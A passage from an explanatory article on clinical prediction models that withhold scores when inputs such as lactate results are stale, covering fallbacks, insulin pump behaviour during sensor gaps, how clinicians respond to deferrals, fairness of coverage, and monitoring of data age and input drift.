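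new α = old α + γ × (target − error),

where the error is 1 if the set left out the actual outcome and 0 if it did not, and γ is the step size. A smaller α produces larger sets and so more abstentions. With a target of 5%, one error lowers α as much as 19 correct sets raise it. Over a long period the share of errors approaches the target, however the data change.

That guarantee covers the long-run average, so the error rate can be high on any particular night. The adjustment also has to wait for outcomes. The ward model predicts events over 24 hours. If a feed fails at 01:30 and recovers at 05:30, the hospital can't confirm that a patient scored at 02:00 stayed stable until 02:00 the next day. The hospital learns of deaths and transfers sooner, but most of the correction would come after the feed had recovered and would make the system abstain too often on good data. For a model that predicts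 readmission within 30 days, the delay is a month.

A hospital can largely avoid both small samples and late outcomes for feed failures by simulating the failures in old records. As Pike did, analysts can delete recent measurements from complete records and rerun the model. Every past patient with a known outcome then becomes a test case for every length of failure, so the hospital can calculate a bound for each length before a real failure happens. The simulation should delete results according to when they became available, so that tests ordered during the failure are also missing.

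Deleting data to simulate missing inputs cannot reproduce the gaps that arise from doctors' choices, because it removes data from sick and healthy patients alike. For those gaps, the hospital has to use real scores that were calculated from old inputs. An ordinary ward has many such scores for lactate. Error bounds from simulated failures hold only for similar real failures. If analysts delete whole feeds but the real fault delays only the results from one analyser, the hospital has no valid bound for the affected patients.

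## What happens after a model abstains

Suppose the hospital adopts the 6-hour limit on lactate, and at 14:00 the system withholds the ward patient's score. If nothing else happens, the nurses get no alert, just as they would have after a score of 7%. The abstention helps the patient only if it leads to something better than a score based on a 14-hour-old lactate. The fallback is whatever the system or the staff do in place of the withheld score.

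### Fallbacks on a hospital ward

There are five common fallbacks, and each depends on something that can also fail.

| Fallback | For the ward patient at 14:00 | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Measure again | A nurse draws blood at 14:10, and the model has the result by about 15:25 | The link to the laboratory is down |
| Wait | The system holds the score until the laboratory reports a sample it already has | Nobody has sent a sample |
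| Use a simpler score | The National Early Warning Score, from her 13:40 vital signs | The monitor feed has stopped too |
| Hand over to a person | A nurse or doctor goes to see her | Hundreds of scores are withheld at once |
| Continue a safe default | Her routine observations go on as planned | She is already getting worse |

Waiting makes sense only if new data are on their way, and it needs a time limit. For example, Epic advises discarding sepsis scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet.

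A simpler score gives an immediate answer but usually a less accurate one, as the South Korean comparison of DeepCARS with the National Early Warning Score showed. A hospital could instead retrain its own model without lactate. A result in *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (Foo and Chang, 2026) favours retraining. Foo and Chang predicted cancer from 30 measurements of cell nuclei in each of 569 breast samples, counting a missed cancer as five times as harmful as a false alarm. The full model had an average loss of 0.086, compared with 0.154 for a model that used only ten of the measurements and 0.184 for one that summarised all 30 in a single number. Leaving inputs out therefore increased the loss less than summarising them in one number, but a three-number summary did better than either, with a loss of 0.107.

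Hospitals should compare candidate fallback scores at the threshold where staff will act on them. In heart disease data from the same study, a three-number summary came closer to the full model's probabilities than a one-number summary did, but it led to worse decisions (a loss of 0.461 compared with 0.433).

Handing patients over to a person takes staff time, and how much depends on the selector. In the earlier example of 1,000 inpatients, the age limit withheld 700 scores and the decision-change limit withheld 90. If each abstention leads to a five-minute chart review, the age limit creates 58 hours of work and the decision-change limit 7.5 hours. The model runs every hour, so the same patients would come up for review again at 15:00. A sensible rule would be to hand over each patient once per data gap, and again only if something changes.

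No ward can review every patient individually during a feed failure, so the fallback has to work for the whole hospital. For example, nurses could calculate early warning scores by hand on their usual rounds while the laboratory phones abnormal results to the wards.

The default also has to cover alerts that are already active. If the system sent an alert for a patient at 13:00 and abstains at 14:00, clearing the alert would make it look as though the patient had recovered. The alert should stay on the screen, with the time it was sent, until a new score or a staff member cancels it.

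### When a new measurement is worth its burden

The earlier calculations used a fixed loss of 0.8 for every abstention, on a scale where a false alert has a loss of 1 and a missed deterioration has a loss of 9. In practice, the loss depends on what staff do after the model abstains. If they test the patient's lactate, the loss is the burden of the test plus the expected loss from the decision they make afterwards.

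Foo and Chang treat this as an optimal stopping problem, in which a clinician can act on the current information or pay for more and decide again later. Let X be the patient's current risk and ℓ(X) the expected loss from the better of the two immediate decisions. For the ward model, ℓ(X) is 9X if X is 10% or less and 1 − X if it is higher. The lowest achievable loss at stage t is

Vₜ = min{ℓ(Xₜ), cₜ + E[Vₜ₊₁]},

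where cₜ is the burden of the next test and E[Vₜ₊₁] is the average loss after its result, given what is known now. The calculation starts from the last possible test, after which someone has to decide, and works backwards. The rule is to test only if the expected reduction in loss exceeds the burden of testing.

If the risk estimates are correct, the average risk after a test equals the risk before it, which is called the martingale property. In the example used for the decision-change limit, a new lactate has a 16.4% chance of putting the ward patient's risk at 22% and an 83.6% chance of putting it at 4%. The weighted average is 7%, the same as the current risk. The test is still useful because staff could respond differently to the two results.

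The hospital could also start with something less burdensome than a blood test, such as having a nurse check the patient for cold hands, mottled skin and new confusion. Suppose this check is abnormal in 20% of patients like her, and 60% of those have a raised lactate, compared with 5.5% of patients whose check is normal. Suppose also that the check is useful only as evidence about lactate, and that its burden is 0.02, compared with 0.10 for a blood test.

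| Option | Loss from the decision | Burden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert now | 0.93 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Stay silent | 0.63 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Test lactate | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Check at the bedside, test lactate only if abnormal | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.52 |

With a fixed abstention loss of 0.8, staying silent was the best choice for a patient at 7% risk, but with either of these fallbacks, abstaining is better. The bedside check does about as well as giving everyone a lactate test, and it spares four out of five patients the blood draw. If the check is normal, the patient's risk is 5%, and a lactate test would reduce the expected loss by only 0.07, which is less than the burden of the test.

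A blood test for the ward patient is worthwhile if its burden is below 0.20, which is equivalent to about 4 minutes of staff time if a false alert takes up 20 minutes. The result takes about 75 minutes to reach the model. If deteriorations are spread evenly over the day, about 0.2% of patients like her would have a raised lactate and deteriorate before the result arrives. This delay adds 0.02 to the loss from testing, which is too little to change the choice here. For a patient whose average risk is already above the threshold, the system can send the alert and request the test at the same time.

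The value of a new lactate test also depends on why the last result is old. A new test would reduce the expected loss by only 0.06 if doctors had chosen not to repeat the test, compared with 0.20 if the laboratory link had failed. After a link failure, someone would have to telephone the laboratory, because a new result would not reach the model either.

Foo and Chang applied the rule to four public datasets, each divided into three stages of information. The table shows the average decision loss at each stage and the total after adding the burden of testing. The stages are not comparable across rows.

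| Prediction | Decision loss, stages 1 / 2 / 3 | Total, stages 1 / 2 / 3 | Best stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.154 / 0.142 / 0.086 | 0.154 / 0.152 / 0.116 | 3 |
| Heart disease | 0.486 / 0.424 / 0.416 | 0.486 / 0.444 / 0.476 | 2 |
| Diabetes | 0.446 / 0.437 / 0.448 | 0.446 / 0.447 / 0.478 | 1 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.918 / 0.911 / 0.816 | 0.918 / 0.921 / 0.846 | 3 |

In the heart disease data, the first stage was an examination at rest, the second an exercise test and the third imaging and invasive findings. The third stage raised the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.898 and changed the recommended action for 12% of patients. But it reduced the decision loss by only 0.008, which was less than the added burden of 0.04, so the extra tests were not worthwhile. The burdens are illustrative, but stopping after the exercise test remained preferable when they were changed moderately.

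The intensive care result is much less convincing. A missed death counted as ten times as harmful as an unnecessary escalation of care, and 8.6% of patients died, so never escalating anyone would have a loss of 0.86. The models at the first two stages did worse than that because their predicted risks were far too high, which led them to flag almost every patient. Even the final model had a Brier score of 0.180, worse than the 0.079 from giving every patient a risk of 8.6%. The stopping rule compares losses calculated from probabilities, so a miscalibrated model can make a test look useful or useless for the wrong reason. The final stage also consisted of age, sex, type of unit, height and weight, which a hospital usually records at admission.

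All four examples add new information. The value of repeating an old test also depends on how far the result has drifted, which the study did not estimate. The study chose the best stage from averages over groups of patients, but clinicians on a ward have to decide for each patient.

### Insulin pumps that lose their glucose readings

An automated insulin delivery system is a clear example of a medical device in daily use that stops adapting its output when its input is too old. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, and an algorithm uses the readings to adjust an insulin pump every few minutes. The pump delivers a continuous background dose, called basal insulin, and larger single doses, called boluses, for meals or to correct high glucose. Too much insulin can make a person lose consciousness, and too little can let dangerous acids build up in the blood within hours. It is therefore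 dangerous for the device to keep acting on an old reading or to switch itself off.

Suppose a woman with diabetes normally needs 1 unit of basal insulin an hour. At 02:00 her glucose is 250 mg/dL, well above target, so the pump raises the rate to 4 units an hour. The sensor then loses contact. If the pump repeated its last decision for three hours, it would deliver 9 units more than her usual basal dose. If each unit lowers her glucose by 50 mg/dL, the extra insulin would be enough to lower it by 450 mg/dL, far more than the 250 mg/dL she started with. If the pump instead went back to her usual rate after 20 minutes, the excess would be 1 unit, enough to lower her glucose by 50 mg/dL.

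ADCES, the American association of diabetes care and education specialists, compared five pump systems in July 2026. All five stop adjusting insulin to sensor readings during a gap in those readings, but they do it in different ways.

| System | Time limit for missing readings | What the pump does | How automation returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnipod 5 | 20 minutes | Delivers a basal rate set by its algorithm, without adjusting it to glucose | By itself, when readings return |
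| Control-IQ (t:slim X2 and Mobi pumps) | 20 minutes | Delivers the basal rates programmed into the pump | By itself, when readings return |
| twiist | More than 15 minutes, with the change made within 30 | Delivers the programmed basal rates | By itself, when readings return |
| MiniMed 780G | A countdown to the end of Safe Basal | Delivers a basal rate set by its algorithm, then the programmed rates if the countdown runs out | After a manual exit, only once the user enters a blood glucose value |
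| iLet | 72 hours on entered blood readings | Continues to automate all doses from those readings, then stops insulin | When the sensor reconnects |

The limits of 15 and 20 minutes are shorter than the algorithms' forecasts. The twiist system bases its adjustments on a prediction of glucose six hours ahead, and Control-IQ predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. A long forecast still needs a correct starting point, so predicting six hours ahead doesn't make a six-hour-old reading acceptable.

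The default rate has to be right when the pump switches to it. With Control-IQ and twiist, the programmed basal rates also affect everyday automated delivery, so someone may notice if a rate is badly wrong. The MiniMed 780G calculates its automated basal rate from recent daily insulin use, and the programmed rates don't affect it, so they could be months out of date by the time the pump falls back on them. Omnipod 5 avoids this problem during a sensor gap because it keeps using a rate set by its algorithm and never switches the user to manual mode. A hospital's fallback can also go out of date if nobody uses it between failures.

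The systems also differ in what the user has to do. Omnipod 5, Control-IQ and twiist continue to deliver basal insulin without any action from the user, which suits someone who is asleep. The MiniMed prompts the user to enter a blood glucose value before the countdown runs out. The iLet prompts the user for values from time to time, which lets it continue to adjust doses and give insulin for meals. It is the only one of the five that replaces the missing measurement. However, the iLet has no manual mode and stops delivering insulin after 72 hours without a sensor. It then displays the user's recent doses to help them plan injections. ADCES calls a backup plan vital for anyone whose sensor may be out for more than 72 hours.

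With automatic return, users don't have to remember to switch automation back on, but the first readings after a gap may be wrong. For example, lying on a glucose sensor can produce falsely low values. After a manual exit, the MiniMed requires a finger-prick reading, which gives an independent glucose measurement before automation resumes. On a ward, the equivalent risk comes from a restored feed that delivers its backlog oldest values first. The system should therefore resume releasing scores once the inputs are within their age limits, which may be some time after the connection comes back.

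As well as when data are missing, the MiniMed enters Safe Basal if it has delivered its maximum or minimum dose for too long, or if it detects that the sensor may be inaccurate. Omnipod 5 limits its automation after a long suspension of insulin, until the user clears an alarm. These checks on insulin delivery can expose a sensor that is still sending readings, but inaccurate ones. A ward system could similarly flag a patient whose score has not changed at all for several hours.

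US regulations require some automated glucose controllers to have a fallback. In 2019 the Food and Drug Administration created a class for controllers that work with separately approved sensors and pumps. Manufacturers in this class must ensure that treatment stays safe when communication is lost or comes back, for instance by having the device return to a preprogrammed insulin rate. They must also show by testing that the device handles and records faults during the gap.

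When its model abstains, an insulin pump can continue at a basal rate because people need some insulin at all times. A ward alert has no such setting to fall back on, and the nearest equivalent is the ward's routine observations. This fallback is safe only if staff carry out the observations whether or not the model is running.

### How clinicians respond when a model defers

In most evaluations of selective prediction, researchers assume that when a model abstains, clinicians decide as they would have without AI. They collect the clinicians' and the model's decisions separately, then calculate how a combined system would have performed. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption on 259 American clinicians, most in hospital medicine.

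The clinicians read case descriptions based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were contributing, and chose whether to give antibiotics, diuretics and steroids. A patient could have any combination of the three conditions, or none. Everyone worked through three cases without AI and then six with it. In those six, 125 clinicians saw all of the model's predictions. The other 134 saw most of them, but for some conditions saw the message "the model defers to you".

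The selector was artificial, because the team used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. It withheld 28 of the 135 predictions, and only about a tenth of those 28 were correct. A real selector would let some wrong predictions through and withhold more correct ones. This design lets researchers study how people respond to an abstention separately from how well the selector works.

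The table covers decisions about those 28 predictions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Unneeded treatments | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |
| Missed treatments | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% (49–76) | 53% (39–67) | 62% (47–74) |
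| Missed diagnoses | 39% (30–48) | 44% (35–54) | 46% (37–56) |

Withholding the predictions removed the increase in unneeded treatments but did not reduce missed ones. Clinicians missed 35% more treatments after a deferral than they did with no AI, a statistically significant rise. Missed diagnoses rose by 18%, which was not significant. Diagnostic accuracy returned almost to its original level only because clinicians also diagnosed fewer conditions that patients didn't have.

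When the model was wrong about a patient who had the condition, its score was at the "unlikely" end of the scale. Clinicians missed 41% of treatments when they saw the predictions and 42% when they saw the message "the model defers to you", so they responded to the message much as they did to a mistaken "unlikely" prediction.

They may have taken the message as reassurance. When a tool meant to point out disease points out none, it is natural to conclude that it found none. Between the three cases without AI and the six with it, everyone in this group had to confirm that a deferral meant the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". But they couldn't continue without choosing that answer, so choosing it doesn't show that they kept it in mind.

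Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the displayed predictions drew attention away from the missing one. If a clinician sees a high score for pneumonia and a deferral for heart failure, pneumonia comes to mind more easily. Comparing cases where another condition scored high with cases where none did would help separate the two explanations. If competing predictions cause the problem, the ward model may not have it, because it has only one output. An earlier study of deferral, on a wildlife conservation task, showed participants either all of the AI's input or none of it, and found that deferral could reduce the harm from wrong predictions.

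On a difficulty scale from 1 to 4, clinicians rated the cases at 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with all predictions and 1.27 with deferrals. Reassurance alone doesn't explain these ratings very well, because people who feel reassured don't usually find a case harder. Some clinicians may have read the deferral as a sign that the case was doubtful and held back treatment because of it. The differences are small, and the team did not test them for significance.

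The effect may fade with experience. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points after a deferral among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision support tool, compared with 2 points among the 78 who had. But the experienced group was also older and included more men and more physicians, and the study was too small for formal comparisons between groups.

The study has other weaknesses. An online case carries less pressure than a real patient, and the clinicians had little training with the tool. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could account for some of the later errors. The evidence against this is that treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 81–83% with it when the model's predictions were mostly correct, although clinicians had good advice to follow in those cases. The study compared each AI group with the no-AI baseline and did not directly test whether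 withholding wrong predictions was better than showing them.

Even so, the results are a good reason not to assume, when evaluating a selective system, that staff who are told the model abstained will find everything they would have found unaided. In the earlier ward example, 16 patients whose scores were withheld went on to deteriorate. If staff miss 31% of such patients on their own, they miss about 5. If the notice of abstention raises that to 42%, they miss nearly 7. These rates come from a different task, but a hospital that assumed unaided performance would not check whether the notices cause staff to miss more patients.

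The ward patient's notice should at least make clear that a missing score doesn't mean low risk, for instance "No score: lactate 14 hours old. Her risk is unknown." It could also give the outcomes of earlier patients with the same notice. Those patients can be much sicker than average when a selector withholds the least confident predictions, as in the earlier ward example, but they may be healthier than average when a limit on the age of inputs withholds the score, because doctors saw no need to repeat the test. Unless the notice includes the observed rate, the same words would mean different things under different selectors. The study's own message had also seemed neutral, and nobody has tested these wordings on clinicians in the study's setting.

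### Who loses coverage

A limit on the age of a model's inputs withholds more scores from patients whom staff measure less often. Sometimes this does little harm, because staff measure these patients less often when they are well. But staff also miss tests because the ward is short-staffed at night, the patient's blood is hard to draw, or the patient and nurses don't share a language.

Suppose two wards each have 500 patients, 10 of whom deteriorate. One ward draws blood twice a day and has 90% coverage, while the other draws it on request and has 40% coverage. On both wards, the system alerts for 60% of the deteriorating patients whose scores it releases.

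| | Blood drawn twice a day | Blood drawn on request |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 90% | 40% |
| Deteriorating patients with a released score | 9 | 4 |
| Sensitivity on released scores | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity over all 10 deteriorating patients | 54% | 24% |

A fairness audit that looked only at released scores would find no difference between the wards, even though patients on the second ward are less than half as likely to get a warning. The hospital can investigate the second ward's low coverage by comparing patients with and without a score. If those without one deteriorate just as often, as they do here, better health doesn't explain the missing tests.

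Selective prediction can also widen accuracy gaps between groups, even when everyone's inputs are up to date. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues showed this in 2021 on five image and text datasets, including one of chest X-rays. As the models abstained more often, average accuracy improved, but the gap between groups often grew, and accuracy fell for some groups. The worst cases occurred when models relied on misleading shortcuts, such as associating a disease with the medical devices visible on the X-ray.

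In a hypothetical example, a model makes 1,000 predictions for a large group and 100 for a small group in which its shortcut usually gives the wrong answer. The selector withholds every doubtful prediction.

| | Large group | Small group | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident predictions (errors) | 800 (16) | 60 (36) | 860 (52) |
| Doubtful predictions (errors) | 200 (60) | 40 (18) | 240 (78) |
| Error rate before abstention | 7.6% | 54% | 11.8% |
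| Error rate after abstention | 2% | 60% | 6.0% |

Abstention halves the overall error rate but raises the small group's error rate from 54% to 60%. In that group, the model is most confident when it relies on the shortcut, so the selector keeps the worst predictions. Jones and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about how confidence is distributed, abstention improves accuracy on a group if the model's initial accuracy on it is above 50%, and reduces it if the initial accuracy is below 50%.

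The same mechanism could affect old inputs. If a ward model has learned that patients without a recent lactate result are usually well, it will give confident low scores to sick patients on a ward that seldom measures lactate, and a selector based on confidence would release those scores.

Separate cutoffs for each group don't solve the problem. In the table, no confidence cutoff gives the small group an acceptable error rate, so the hospital would have to withhold every prediction for that group. Jones and colleagues instead trained the model to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention, and abstaining then improved accuracy in all of them.

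Clinicians' responses can add to the inequality. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, wrong predictions lowered treatment accuracy by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 points among physicians. Withholding the wrong predictions recovered 13 points for the first group but only 2 for physicians. In both groups, the rate of missed treatments stayed about 10 points above the level without AI. These figures are exploratory, but if the pattern is real, the effect of an abstention on a patient depends partly on which type of clinician is treating them.

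Insulin pump users whose insurers delay a replacement sensor, or who live where sensors are in short supply, lose automated insulin delivery for days even though the algorithm has not failed. They then depend on programmed rates or injections, and perhaps on skills they have had little reason to practise.

When coverage is low because inputs are old, new measurements can restore it without changing the model, but they require more blood draws and more work. If a ward can draw blood from only 20 of the 90 patients for whom a new lactate result might change the decision, the stopping rule would prioritize those with the largest expected reduction in loss. But the hospital has to estimate that reduction from past records, which contain little data on patients who are rarely tested. It could reserve a few of the 20 tests for patients chosen at random from those who have gone longest without a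 test, which would give this group some coverage and show whether the estimates hold for them.

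## Monitoring data age and abstention in a deployed system

A nurse who receives the notice "No score: lactate 14 hours old" can act on it for that patient, but she can't tell from it whether the system is withholding twice as many scores as last week or whether the laboratory link has just failed for the whole hospital. Detecting these problems requires a record of every score, including the withheld ones.

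### What to log at each prediction

The table gives a log entry for the ward patient's 14:00 score under the 6-hour limit on lactate.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Query time | 14:00 |
| Lactate | 1.4 mmol/L, collected 00:00, available 01:15, age 14 h |
| Heart rate | 88, collected 13:40, available 13:41, age 20 min |
| Model version | 2.3 |
| Predicted risk | 7%, calculated but not displayed |
| Selector | Lactate age 14 h, limit 6 h |
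| Decision | Withheld |
| Why there is no newer lactate | No test ordered, laboratory link working |
| Fallback | Blood drawn 14:10, result 15:25, new score 16:00 |

The log should include the withheld 7% of scores, because without them nobody can check later whether the age limit blocked the right ones. It should also record the age limit, which may change. In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to decisions about replacing a model. Their software has to store the measured values, the thresholds in force, the identity of the dataset and the reason for each decision.

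Hospitals can also use such entries to investigate individual failures. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes that hospitals hold blameless reviews of AI errors and near misses, in which investigators can examine the model version, audit logs and the origin of the source data. Each review ends with a corrective action, a person responsible for it and a timeline. The proposal includes cases in which the AI's contribution is uncertain, so it would cover a patient who deteriorated two hours after an abstention.

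A log of scores omits any score the system never calculated, so the hospital also needs to count the entries. A hospital with 1,000 inpatients scored hourly should find about 24,000 a day. This count would have exposed the ten days of failed runs in Michigan. *From compute to care* reports that an early warning system called CHARTwatch was down for 52.5 of 14,016 hours, including 32.5 hours of unplanned downtime. Its uptime was 99.6%, but that figure doesn't show whether the inputs were current while the system ran.

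The average age of data can hide the few patients whose data are badly out of date. Suppose that on a ward of 25 patients, 23 have a heart rate that is 20 minutes old and two have one from nine hours ago because their sensors came off. The average age is about an hour and the median is 20 minutes, which both look fine, but 8% of the patients have a heart rate past its 4-hour shelf life. The hospital should therefore calculate this percentage for each variable and ward, along with the 90th percentile of age, and do so at fixed times of day so that each patient counts once.

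Data from the first weeks of use need the closest comparison with the training data. *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model* reports that key variables were missing unexpectedly often when researchers connected a leukaemia model with 84 variables to a Danish record system.

The hospital should track abstention rates and withheld events for each ward and patient group, as well as the share of abstentions after which staff completed the fallback. If the system withholds 90 scores and nurses take a new sample from only 30 of those patients, the rest have neither a score nor a new sample.

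### Telling a feed failure from a rarely measured patient

A monitor can't detect a feed failure from one patient's data age. The table shows the ages of four patients' lactate results at 14:00, and what they would be at 15:00 if the laboratory link kept working or if it broke at 14:00.

| Patient | 14:00 | 15:00, link working | 15:00, link broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ward patient | 14 h | 15 h | 15 h |
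| Second patient | 5 h | 1 h 20 min | 6 h |
| Third patient | 2 h | 3 h | 3 h |
| Fourth patient | 9 h | 1 h 45 min | 10 h |
| Average | 7 h 30 min | 5 h 16 min | 8 h 30 min |

The first and third patients look the same whether the link is working or broken. Each patient's data age rises and resets separately when the link is working, but if it breaks, none of them reset, so the average data age rises by exactly one minute per minute.

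The simplest alarm measures how long it has been since a new result arrived for anyone. Suppose results arrive independently at an average rate of λ per hour. After any one result, the chance that the next takes longer than s hours is e^(−λs). Since there are λ such gaps per hour, an alarm set to go off after s hours of silence produces

λe^(−λs)

false alarms per hour. If the hospital will tolerate f false alarms per hour, the limit is

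s = ln(λ/f) / λ.

The table sets f at one false alarm a year, or 1/8,760 per hour, with invented arrival rates.

| Stream | Arrivals per hour | Silence before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Lactates, day | 50 | 16 min |
| Lactates, night | 5 | 2 h 8 min |
| All blood specimens, day | 150 | 6 min |
| All blood specimens, night | 20 | 36 min |

The limit has to be longer at night because fewer samples arrive. A hospital that kept the 16-minute daytime limit for lactates overnight would get more than one false alarm an hour. Pooling everything that travels over the same link shortens the wait from over two hours to 36 minutes. The monitor should count specimens rather than results, because one tube of blood can produce a dozen results at once, and these are not independent arrivals.

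The formula fails for measurements that staff take in rounds. If nurses on a 25-bed ward record each patient's pulse every four hours, the average rate is 6.25 an hour and the formula gives a limit of 1 hour 45 minutes. But the pulses all arrive within about 40 minutes, and then none arrive for more than three hours, so the alarm would go off after every round. Pooling wards doesn't help much if they all do their rounds at the same times, or at shift change, when staff throughout the hospital stop charting. For these data the hospital can use the schedule instead and raise an alarm if, for example, a round is due at 10:00 and no pulses have been recorded by 11:00.

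Another remedy is to send a test message through each link every minute. If the test message arrives but no pulse readings do, the link is working and the nurses are busy. The test doesn't detect faults upstream of the link, such as a broken analyser.

Partial failures are harder to detect in a hospital-wide count. Suppose five analysers each process 30 specimens an hour and one of them stops. The hourly total falls from 150 to 120, which is 2.4 standard deviations below normal, and chance alone would produce a drop that large about once every five days. A separate silence alarm on that analyser would go off after 25 minutes. The alarm should ignore repeated copies of old results, since a faulty link can keep sending them.

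The decision-change calculation can also use the alarm to distinguish a lactate result that is old because doctors chose not to repeat the test from one that is old because the link failed. Scores released between the failure and the alarm need checking afterwards, because the software calculated them as if doctors had chosen not to repeat the test.

In *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools*, George, Ellis and colleagues (2023) report a 77-day silent trial at MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Texas. Their model predicted emergency visits within 30 days, but staff did not see the results. For two weeks, a fault in the connection to the record system sharply reduced the number of predictions, and the team's weekly checks detected it. Each new laboratory value, vital sign or cancer stage in their data created a new observation to predict from,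 so less data meant fewer predictions. A ward model that runs every hour would keep producing the same number of scores during a similar fault.

### Control limits on the abstention rate

Suppose the ward system uses the decision-change limit and normally withholds 9% of its 1,000 scores at each run. If patients were independent, random variation would keep the rate within

9% ± 3 × √(0.09 × 0.91 / 1,000),

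or 6.3% to 11.7%, in nearly every run. In practice the range is wider, because patients resemble one another on the same day and weekends differ from weekdays. If the 14:00 rate over the past three months had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, limits of 3% and 15% would be more realistic.

The lower limit is as useful as the upper one. If a software update starts calculating age from the time of the last edit, old values look new and the abstention rate falls. Staff would probably welcome the change because they would see more scores and fewer notices.

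The abstention rate responds slowly to feed failures. With the 6-hour limit on lactate, the system normally withholds 70% of scores. If the laboratory link fails, about 50 more patients pass the limit each hour, so the rate rises by 5 percentage points an hour. Even if the normal range is narrow because it assumes that patients are independent, the rate takes 52 minutes to leave it, whereas the silence alarm goes off after 16 minutes.

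Abstention rates are better for finding gradual problems, such as a ward that has stopped repeating lactate tests, but only if the rate can change. Some systems have a fixed abstention budget and withhold the most doubtful 5% of scores whatever the inputs are like. If the system recalculates the cutoff for every batch to keep to that budget, the rate stays at 5% even during a failure.

### Tests for input shift

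A common measure of input shift, which George and colleagues also used, is the population stability index. It divides a variable into bands and compares the current share of patients in each band, p, with the usual share, q:

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p/q).

Suppose 30% of lactates are normally under 6 hours old, 40% are between 6 and 24 hours old, and 30% are older or missing. Five hours into a feed failure, the shares are 5%, 58% and 37%. The population stability index for these ages is 0.53, and analysts often treat anything above 0.25 as a major shift. If they calculated the index from the lactate values instead, it would stay close to zero because the software carries the same values forward. The hospital therefore has to test the ages as well as the values.

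AEGIS, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026 by a team from the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden, is the most detailed recent proposal for turning such tests into decisions. At each round of new data, the software checks whether a retrained model can replace the current one and, separately, whether the current one is still safe. The first check leads to one of four decisions: approve, approve with closer monitoring, send for clinical review, or reject. The second can raise an alarm alongside any of them.

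The drift score in AEGIS is based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The software applies the test to 34 inputs, corrects for the number of tests, and calculates the share of inputs that have shifted significantly. Under the rules listed in the preprint, a score of 0.30 to 0.70 counts as minor drift and a score above 0.90 as major drift, so a score of 0.80 triggers neither response.

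Afdideh and colleagues tested the system on a sepsis model with public intensive care data. They used ordinary data for the first six rounds, all of which ended in approval, and then designed five more to provoke particular decisions. Sensitivity is measured for the new model on a fixed test set of 4,067 patients.

| Round | New data | Drift score | Sensitivity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Half from another hospital | 0.41 | 0.809 | Approve with closer monitoring |
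| 7 | Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.702 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 patients with distorted inputs | 1.00 | 0.697 | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | Ordinary | 0.03 | 0.824 | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 patients with corrupted inputs and outcomes | 1.00 | 0.428 | Reject, with alarm |

The software sent the seventh model for review because its sensitivity was 0.021 below that of the first approved model, more than the tolerance of 0.015. It approved the eighth model, although that model was slightly worse. Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge that the eighth model would have gone to clinical review without the alarm channel, and attribute the difference to a rule that defers the comparison. A hospital might reasonably want both the review and the alarm.

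The team also tested the drift score on a real difference between two hospitals, which is better evidence. They drew 100 batches of patients from each hospital and compared the batches with a reference group from the first hospital.

| Patients per batch | Average drift score, other hospital | Batches flagged, other hospital | Batches flagged, same hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0% | 0% |
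| 100 | 0.15 | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 0.27 | 11% | 0% |
| 500 | 0.40 | 100% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 100% | 0% |

The difference between the hospitals was the same in every row, but the drift score rose with batch size because larger samples make smaller differences significant. With a fixed threshold of 0.30, a ward of 25 therefore needs a larger difference to trigger an alert than a hospital of 1,000. The score separated the two kinds of batch perfectly from 100 patients upwards, so a threshold set for each batch size would detect the shift much earlier. No batch reached 0.90, so even moving the model to another hospital would not have triggered the major-drift alarm.

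AEGIS as tested would also detect stale inputs poorly. Its inputs summarise each variable over the whole intensive care stay, for instance by its average and last value, and none records how old the last value is. Adding these ages to the 34 inputs would be a small change, but nobody has tested it.

A second trial, on brain tumour scans, exposed a weakness of fixed test sets. After the team added scans from before surgery to the training data, the model's overlap with experts' outlines on new scans rose from 0.89 to 0.93 over four rounds. On the fixed test set, which contained only scans from after treatment, the overlap fell from 0.74 to 0.71, and the software rejected the new models. Rejecting them is right for a hospital that still scans patients after treatment, but if practice has changed permanently, a fixed test set can keep an outdated model in use.

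### Outcomes that arrive late or that the alerts have changed

Input tests can't show whether predictions have become worse, because that requires outcome data. George and colleagues distinguish leading indicators, such as prediction volume and input shift, from lagging ones, such as AUROC, which they could calculate only after 30 days. They set rules to issue an alert if AUROC falls by 0.10 from its original value, overall or in any patient group, and to investigate if a breach lasts two weeks. Over the trial, AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.76 overall and from 0.81 to 0.71 for Hispanic or Latino patients. In these rounded figures, the drop for Hispanic or Latino patients equals the alert threshold.

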